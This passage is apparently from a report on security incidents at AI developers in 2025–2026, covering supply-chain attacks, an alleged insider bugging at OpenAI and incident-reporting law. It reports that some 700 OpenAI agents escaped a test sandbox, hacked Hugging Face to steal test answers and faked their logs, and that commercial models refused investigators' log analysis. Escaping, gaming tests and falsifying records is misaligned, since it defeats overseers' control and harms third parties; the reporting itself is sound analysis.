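OpenAI was still introducing the second fix when the next attack came. On 11 May, a group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into 42 software packages from TanStack, another free project, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The code reached two OpenAI employees' computers and stole credentials from some of the company's internal code repositories. Neither computer had the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

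OpenAI's containment was thorough, judging by its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). It isolated the two computers, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected code repositories, temporarily restricted code releases and hired an outside firm to investigate. But those repositories contained the certificates for its iPhone, Mac and Windows apps, so Mac users had to update their apps for the second time in about two months.

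OpenAI had 41 days between the two attacks. Companies normally introduce a setting like this in stages because it can break software that engineers depend on. But OpenAI could have started with employees who had access to the certificates, since it had just learned what losing a certificate would involve. It did not explain in its notice why it chose the order it did.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, was attacked in July 2026. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then used stolen credentials to spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack from start to finish, in many thousands of actions. The attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials. When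 the company published its notice, it was still checking whether the attacker had also reached customers' data.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alarms had been slower to reach responders at weekends, a weakness that may also have delayed Anthropic's report to the police in August.

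The investigators wanted an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the leading commercial models refused because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could presumably lift the restriction for its own security staff. Other organisations should choose and test a model before an incident.

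| | Mixpanel | Axios | TanStack | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | By 8 or 9 November 2025 (accounts differ) | 31 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 or soon after | A weekend in July 2026 |
| Detection | Mixpanel: 8 or 9 November; OpenAI received the data on 25 November | Not public | Not public, but by 13 May | Same week as the disclosure |
| Disclosure | 26 November 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 13 May 2026 | 16 July 2026 |

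OpenAI gives no detection date for either of the 2026 attacks that affected it, so outsiders can't tell whether it spent the ten days between the Axios attack and the disclosure finding the problem or deciding what to say. Publishing the dates would not weaken the company's security.

A chain of suppliers can lengthen the delays. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered one breach on 6 October 2026. A second followed on 23 and 24 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. Notion, which makes software for organising work, was a Fireworks customer, though its users had probably never heard of Fireworks or the cloud provider. Notion heard of the incident on 2 November, Greig reported, and learned only on 6 November that the attackers might have its customers' data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised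 in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers had obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, among others, signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*, 2026). The Hugging Face case supports the warning, since the attacker's agents worked through a weekend at a pace people could not have matched. In OpenAI's cases, however, the outcome depended on conventional precautions, such as waiting before installing new software.

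### Threats to data centres

An attacker can damage an AI company without breaking into its network. Sabotaging a data centre, the threat the Soufan Center found most often, could stop both training and the products that run there.

Many developers rent their computers, so another company may control the guards, alarms and power supply at a site. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts specify who does what in an incident and who may act on the customer's behalf. For a data centre, the contract would state who can order an evacuation or cut the power, and how quickly the operator must call the developer. Without these terms, the developer may not learn of a bomb threat made to the operator until its model stops responding.

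Building security and network security staff also need to talk to each other, because some attacks involve both the building and the network. A door may have been forced by a vandal or by somebody who wants to tamper with a machine. Nelson and colleagues advise recording every successful and failed attempt to enter a controlled area, the movement of equipment in and out, and any sign of tampering with locks. At level 5, Thiergart and colleagues would also bar anyone from entering the most sensitive areas alone and add entrances that stop people from slipping in behind an employee, as the man with the envelope did at Anthropic.

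To survive the loss of a site, a developer needs spare capacity elsewhere and a recent copy of its work. Keeping copies of the model weights in several buildings protects them against arson, but each copy is another that spies could steal, so a company worried mainly about spies would keep the weights in one building. An encrypted backup at a second site is a reasonable compromise, provided that the keys are stored elsewhere and the second site is as hard to enter as the first.

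## Investigating suspected insiders

Locks, encryption and limits on outgoing data work better against strangers than against insiders, who already have access. In the earlier example, an engineer's account starts copying files at 2 a.m. from a server she has never used. An intruder may have stolen her password, or she may have an urgent job that nobody mentioned to the security team. But if she is stealing the files, phoning her to check would warn her.

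Insiders have already stolen AI secrets. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies in China, according to the Department of Justice. A San Francisco jury later convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). A grand jury has also indicted three other engineers over alleged thefts from Google and other companies (Department of Justice, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*).

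### How an insider programme works

An insider programme starts by giving people access only to what they need for their jobs. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, and 50 of them work on a secret training method. If only those 50 can open the documents about it, investigators can work through the list of possible leakers in a week, rather than having to consider all 5,000 employees. Managers have to review permissions regularly, because people who change projects tend to keep their old ones. Restricting access also slows work, since researchers learn a lot from reading each other's results.

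Logs record who opened which file, whose badge opened which door and what each account did. The company needs to keep copies where the people being logged, including system administrators, can't edit them. AI developers also have a newer kind of log, the questions employees ask internal AI agents, which can reveal what someone is looking for before they find it.

Analysts search the logs for indicators, such as downloading far more than usual, opening files unrelated to one's job, or sending work to a personal account. No single indicator proves much, but combinations can narrow the search. Suppose that in one month, 150 of a company's 5,000 employees (3%) ask an internal agent where executives meet, and 50 (1%) spend time near the executive meeting rooms on ten different days. If the two behaviors are unrelated, only about one or two innocent people will do both (5,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 1.5).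 In practice, the overlap will be larger because executive assistants who book rooms will do both, but an analyst could still check everyone in it by hand in a morning.

Producing that overlap every month would mean constantly tracking everyone's movements and questions. Running the search only after something has gone wrong is less intrusive, and the company loses little by waiting if it has kept the logs.

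Nationality is a bad indicator of whether someone is an insider threat, because almost everyone from any given country is innocent. Singling out staff by nationality also risks a discrimination claim. A company can instead require all staff to disclose outside work and approaches from foreign governments, then question anyone who hides either.

If the indicators justify an inquiry, a small group should run it confidentially. Anthropic has advertised for someone to lead such investigations from start to finish, using both technical analysis and sensitive interviews, according to a job-board summary of its posting *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence*. The investigator usually needs a lawyer and someone from human resources, but not the suspect's manager, who might be involved or accidentally reveal the inquiry. Secrecy protects the evidence, and it also protects the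 suspect, because a rumour that he is a spy can damage his reputation for years after an inquiry clears him. Investigators should look for innocent explanations from the beginning and normally interview the suspect last, since the interview reveals the inquiry to him.

Evidence is easy to ruin. An employee who finds a strange device and plugs it into a laptop may erase the device's files or infect the laptop. A trained examiner copies the device's memory, works only on the copy, and keeps a record of everyone who handles the original. Without these steps, a defence lawyer can argue that somebody altered the evidence.

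The company must also decide when to remove the suspect's access, as incident handlers must with an intruder. A reasonable compromise is to withdraw access to the most valuable material, such as model weights, during a routine permissions review, and leave the rest until investigators are ready. They then have to remove all remaining access at once, including the badge, passwords, digital keys and the credentials of any AI agent working on the suspect's behalf. A forgotten agent could keep copying files after the suspect has left.

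The company can dismiss an employee on its own authority, but it needs the police to search a home or get records from another company. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches generally don't apply to a private employer, but a court may treat a search that the police requested as a police search. Once the police are involved, the company should therefore write down who asked for each step of the investigation.

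### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI had to investigate a suspected insider in autumn 2026. The suspect, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint, and *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives more detail from the FBI agent's sworn statement. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

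The FBI alleges that in about mid-August Alfozan asked OpenAI's internal "productivity agent" which meeting rooms held six or more people and where staff usually met external partners. It alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegations come from a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

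Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife asked for help building a continuous audio recorder. The requests covered live listening, an encrypted memory card, and a second and third unit. The FBI attributes them to Alfozan because the account contained references to his own chatbot account and shared identifiers and internet addresses with it. Prosecutors have not charged his wife. At the time of Gioino's article, it was not known which company ran the chatbot.

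On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room. It was a circuit board the size of a thumb, with a microphone and a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, which they used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device around 28 September.

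The room had no camera at that point. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near it on ten days in September, including from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. on the 28th, the day somebody compiled the recorder's software. OpenAI began working with the FBI, and by 5 October the room had a camera. At 1:20 p.m. that day, it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier, although a picture caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes this footage as showing him planting it.

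Also on 5 October, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board, and removed the board. He collected the bag the next day and sent a list of items he said had been stolen, which included a credit card, about $500 and a pair of AirPods, but no recording board.

The FBI arrested him on Friday 9 October. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for the 12th, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. OpenAI had dismissed him by the time the complaint became public on the 13th, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

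OpenAI seems to have handled the discovery well. Its staff found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, and investigators used the camera to identify a suspect within a week. Taking the board from the bag was riskier. It may have kept a second recorder out of another room, but it also gave Alfozan reason to suspect, days before his flight, that someone knew what he was doing. The defence might also ask whether the guards searched the bag on their own initiative or because the FBI wanted them to.

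Prevention was weaker. A rule about who may book a room doesn't stop anyone from walking into it, and an executive meeting room should have a lock that records each entry. The August questions were another chance to notice something, because although asking which rooms hold six people is harmless, a security team has fair reason to ask why an engineer wants to know who will meet Saudi ministers when his job has nothing to do with it. When Gioino's article appeared, OpenAI had not answered *Fortune*'s question about whether the prompts had alerted it before it found the recorder. OpenAI also hasn't explained how its models helped with the case, if they did.

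### Allegations and findings

Alfozan faces one count under the federal Wiretap Act, with a maximum sentence of five years. The charge covers "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept conversations, so an attempt is enough. That helps the prosecution, because nobody has shown that the recorder captured anything.

| Claim | Public evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alfozan hid the recorder | Chatbot requests, footage from near the room, the second board, and the video of 5 October; no footage of the installation | Charged; he denies it |
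| It recorded conversations | None; OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from its copy of the card | Not established |
| He took source code or customer data | None; OpenAI said it found no proof | Not charged |
| He acted for Saudi Arabia | Contact with a member of the royal family and alleged official help with travel and bail | Not charged; prosecutors say they are still investigating |

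The case that he hid the recorder looks fairly strong, because several separate kinds of evidence point to him, but the case that he was a spy is much weaker. In a filing on 18 October, prosecutors wrote that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They did not commit to a motive, writing that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. He might have stolen secrets to impress a possible employer, or he might only have been looking for a job.

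Prosecutors also alleged that the Saudi government booked the family's flights. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the sum, which the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, compared to a blank cheque. Governments help citizens in trouble abroad, so the bail offer is little evidence of what happened in September. Flights booked before the arrest are harder to explain as consular help, though an employer trying to hire him might also have arranged them.

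Senior officials went further than the complaint, which does not allege spying. FBI director Kash Patel linked the case to the bureau's counterintelligence work, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of "foreign threats", but neither statement is evidence of spying.

Tse jailed Alfozan on 19 October as a flight risk but on 24 November ordered his release on a $1 million bond, half from Alfozan and half guaranteed by three friends. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was "no spy story" under discussion at that point. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese summary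 of CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation had finished.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to put him back in jail, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, who presided over Ding's trial. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chhabria was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. The two sides are also arguing over whether the defence may use Claude, made by OpenAI's main rival, to review the evidence.

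### Years of warnings from staff

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised to hear about the recorder. In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

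They complained mainly that too many people could see too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

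OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository doesn't contain all its code or its model weights. One of Reuters' five sources confirmed that OpenAI has also restricted access to sensitive research. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security, but she did not say that the warnings were false. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI has since moved engineers into security work.

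The sources are anonymous, and former employees may have grudges. But five people gave similar accounts, and in its reply OpenAI mostly described limits on the problem instead of denying it. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Tighter control of code would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room. The internal agent connects the two stories. When documents are scattered across thousands of pages, an employee who is allowed to read them all may never find the useful ones. An agent with the same permissions can find them in seconds, which makes overly broad permissions much more dangerous. A developer could reduce the risk by making the agent answer only from material the employee needs for current work, and by treating executives' travel plans as confidential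 by default.

### The three dismissals

The same controls can be used against employees who think the company is doing something dangerous. If a safety researcher copied a confidential file containing an alarming test result and sent it to an outside expert, her activity logs would look much like a thief's.

OpenAI faced a dispute of this kind when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It announced the dismissals on 9 October, the day the FBI arrested Alfozan, and cited a "breach of trust". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes the company's explanation that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said an investigation had established this and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

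The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

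Both sides could be partly right. An employee can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still send it something he was not allowed to share. A company can also enforce a real rule selectively, punishing a critic for a breach it ignores when people it likes commit it. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the three sent, which rule forbade it, whether they had been told about the rule, and how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same. OpenAI has not published enough of this for anyone to judge.

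No public evidence connects the three researchers to Alfozan, and it would be unfair to group them with someone accused of bugging a room. But OpenAI made that easier to do by being vague. In November, Widmann told Reuters that "the actions we've taken recently" showed the security programme was working, but she did not specify which actions she meant. A current employee could easily have thought she was including the dismissals.

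A badly handled case can also harm the security team. The employees who warned about the code repository were doing what an insider programme depends on staff to do. If staff think criticism leads to an investigation, fewer will report an unlocked room or a colleague who is behaving strangely.

### Keeping an inquiry from becoming a reprisal

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its main safety commitments, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation if they used it. Staff could send reports about the officer who runs the policy to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

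Those promises are useful, but they cover only breaches of one policy. An employee's complaint about the monitoring of peaceful activists, for example, might not be covered. OpenAI also has a published policy on raising concerns that forbids retaliation, but it did not prevent the dispute in October. A ban on retaliation does little to resolve a dispute when the company says it dismissed someone for a different reason, so the procedure it follows before the dismissal matters more.

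The first safeguard is to write down the grounds for a search before anyone searches the logs. The investigator records what information went missing, which rule protects it, and which people and dates the search will cover. This makes it harder for investigators to start with a troublesome employee and read through two years of messages until they find a violation. If they find a different breach, they should need permission to pursue it.

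Searches need to exclude protected channels. If staff can report a danger to a board member, a regulator or their own lawyer, investigators should not be able to read those messages or see who sent them. The company needs to enforce this technically as well as promise it, because an anonymous web form offers little protection if network logs record who opened it and when.

Before the company punishes anybody, the case should then go to an independent reviewer who does not report to a manager the employee has criticised. For a safety researcher at a large developer, an outside law firm that answers to independent directors would be a sensible choice. The firm would still work for the company, which limits its independence, but it would have less reason to protect a particular executive. The most useful question for the reviewer is whether the company would also have dismissed someone who shared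 the same file with the same evaluator to praise the model, because if not, the company is punishing the criticism.

The employer should also give the employee the grounds for dismissal in writing and a chance to answer them before dismissing them. Investigators may need to delay this if they suspect theft for a foreign government, because a warned employee could destroy evidence or flee abroad. That reason for delay is much weaker when the dispute is about how the employee spoke to a known evaluator.

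California law provides some protection if these internal safeguards fail. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, part of its frontier AI law, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of that law. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made a report.

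The law makes it easier for an employee to win in court. She only has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. An honest company could use written grounds and an independent review as evidence here too.

However, the section protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Section 1102.5, California's older and broader whistleblower law, also mainly protects reports to government bodies and people inside the company. Neither mentions independent evaluators such as METR. A researcher who reports a danger to her manager and then to an evaluator may therefore be protected only for the first report.

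Developers could close much of that gap themselves. They already choose which evaluators test their models, so they could give staff a written list of those evaluators, with what staff may share with each one and whom to ask about anything else. Staff who kept to the list would know they were safe, and a company that dismissed someone for going outside it could cite the rule that person had broken.

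## Legal duties to report security incidents

As of December 2026, whether a developer must legally report a theft of model weights depends on where it operates, whether its shares trade publicly and, in California, whether the theft has killed or injured anyone.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed amendments in March 2026 aligning it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to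 report serious incidents since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out the deadlines. The US securities rule, item 1.05 of Form 8-K, dates from 2023 and covers publicly traded companies, which have included Anthropic since 19 November.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Weights copied, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | No report |
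| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so; 24 hours if the risk is imminent, as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, as in California | No report |
| EU AI Act, article 55 | An AI incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Doubtful |
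| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | The harms listed in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | As under the Act | Report within 5 days |
| US Form 8-K, item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that the company determines to be material | 4 business days after that determination | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it | Report if material |

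Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California's law inspired both the Illinois and New York frameworks.

### What California counts as an incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

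- unauthorised access to, modification of or copying of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

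A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded human control.

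A theft of weights that injures nobody is therefore not normally reportable, and the law's history confirms that reading. The July 2025 draft covered thefts that could create safety risks, but lawmakers narrowed it on 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). The official analysis of the amended bill, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the narrower categories as incidents that "actually result in harm". The statute's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include weight thefts that cause "damage to, or loss of, property", and the Legislature could have used that definition for the reporting duty too.

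A narrow exception might apply if an AI agent broke in and stole a leading model's weights without human oversight. The law counts intangible property, and the weights could be worth more than $1 billion. But the loss must arise from something a frontier model did, so theft by a human would not qualify. Even if an AI agent took the weights, the developer could argue that it still has its own copy. A fall in the company's share value does not count as a loss.

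A theft can also become reportable later. Suppose the thief removes the model's safety training, and a year later somebody uses the copy to make a poison that injures a family. The developer would have 15 days to report the incident after discovering that the theft had led to the injury, but it might never make the connection. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a developer that expects its stolen model to kill someone soon may have no duty under SB 53 to warn anybody until the model has hurt a person.

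The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrow threshold, telling the news site Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a good reason to leave out stolen email addresses, but not stolen model weights. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, so the state needs the warning before that copy causes anyone harm.

### One theft under every rule

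Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model from a publicly traded San Francisco developer that has signed the EU code. The company discovers the theft on Monday 7 December 2026, and nobody has been hurt.

The developer does not have to report to California or New York. That would not change in January, because the amended bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which may exclude an unreleased model kept in California. The original New York bill would probably have required a report, since it covered incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred.

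Under the EU code, the company has until Saturday 12 December to send an initial report. A lawyer could argue that the duty does not yet cover an unreleased model, because the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, but a careful signatory would report anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused to. A company that has not signed would have to decide whether the theft is "serious harm to property" under the Act itself, and whether an AI system caused it.

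The securities rule requires the company to decide without unreasonable delay whether the theft is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the company decides on Wednesday 9 December that the theft is material, it must file by Tuesday 15 December. Anthropic would struggle to argue that the loss of an unreleased model is immaterial, because its business depends on its models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could argue this more easily, because it earns so much from advertising. A developer without publicly traded shares would normally have nothing to file.

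The securities filing is the only one of these reports the public would see. It would describe the nature, scope and timing of the theft and its likely effect on the business, but it would not have to explain what a criminal could do with the model. California's emergency officials would learn of the theft no earlier than investors, unless the company chose to contact them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

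An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested California's definition. The attackers, about 700 AI agents, turned out to be OpenAI's. According to Mission Local, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet during an internal cybersecurity test, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. No injury had come to light, which seems to rule out the categories that require one. The deception category comes closer to applying, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The statute excludes deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion does not appear to cover its evaluation, although KQED reports that it does. The state may still have been right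 that no report was required, because the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Californians learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it invited. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). California can therefore sue a developer over an incident that state officials say the developer had no duty to report.

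### What happens to the reports

Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law exempts the reports from public records requests, though officials may share them with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The page shows no published reports so far.

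The first summary may reveal little. In 2025 San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies large enough to fall under the law's main duties: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Officials have a reason to be vague, because readers could easily guess which of the five had suffered a serious incident. A summary with no incidents could mean either that none occurred or that companies failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

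New York's reports will be exempt from public records requests, and the state's first yearly summary is due in 2028, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The EU must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports it receives. GovAI criticises the EU system for requiring neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

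The maximum penalties differ widely. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they fail to. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million. Halting the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example for ten hours would waste about $1 million, the same as California's maximum fine for one violation.

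SB 53 could also penalise the developer in the hypothetical theft. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. The attorney general could sue if the company had not followed its framework or had falsely claimed to follow it, even though the theft itself was not reportable.

None of these rules requires a developer to report a threat against its staff. Moreno-Gama's alleged attack on Altman's home, for example, involved neither a frontier model's behaviour nor an intrusion into a computer system. California's workplace violence law requires employers to log such incidents, and federal law lets companies give police a user's data in an emergency, but neither creates a general duty to tell the police about a threat.

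### Federal law and proposed changes

No federal law overrode the state rules in early December 2026. A federal executive order on state AI laws does not itself override them, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but that nobody had formally introduced it. California and New York would both let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own, if state officials approved that rule.

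California may soon strengthen its law. OpenAI asked the state to do so in August, after the Hugging Face attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November the state released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement does not specify whether a theft without injuries would become reportable. GovAI wants mandatory reports to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover a theft of model weights that nobody had yet used to cause harm, if such a theft counted as a near miss.

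### The case against fast reporting

Short reporting deadlines can distract the people trying to stop an attack. In the first three days, the engineers who understand the intrusion also have to contain it, and answering regulators' questions takes some of their time. Early reports are also often wrong. OpenAI, for example, had to add affected ChatGPT users to its first notice about Mixpanel. Public disclosure can also warn the intruder while incident handlers are quietly watching him to learn how he got in. He may then erase his traces or copy whatever he can before they lock him out.

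A public filing is much more likely than a confidential report to warn an intruder. The securities rule partly allows for this by letting a company leave out technical details that would impede its response, and by letting the US attorney general delay the filing, initially for up to 30 days, if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The four-day deadline also starts running only when the company decides that an incident is material, which gives it some time to investigate but also a reason to decide slowly. New York's 72-hour deadline is harder to put off because it can start running as soon as the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

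Reporting in stages avoids most of the distraction for staff handling an incident. On California's form, a company gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. A lawyer could write that in an hour after one conversation with the incident handlers, and the company can amend it later. The EU code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while a serious incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. GovAI proposes testing a "safe harbor", which would give companies some legal protection for what they disclose, to encourage early and candid reports.

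Confidential reports also carry a risk, because a government file on successful attacks against AI developers would be valuable to spies. The first report should therefore leave out passwords, software flaws and network diagrams. With those limits, California could reasonably require a confidential notice within 72 hours of any confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, even if no one has been hurt. Few companies hold such weights, so the notices should be rare enough for officials to read each one the day it arrives.

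## What companies have publicly promised to change

No law specifies how an AI developer should assess a threat to its staff or when it should call the police, so outsiders mostly depend on what companies promise. A public commitment is a company's published statement that it will do something, whether or not the statement is legally enforceable. Some commitments are easy to check, such as publishing a report by Friday, but others, such as "strengthening" defences, are so vague that they are almost impossible to break.

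Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Action: is the promised step specific enough that someone could tell if the company had not taken it?
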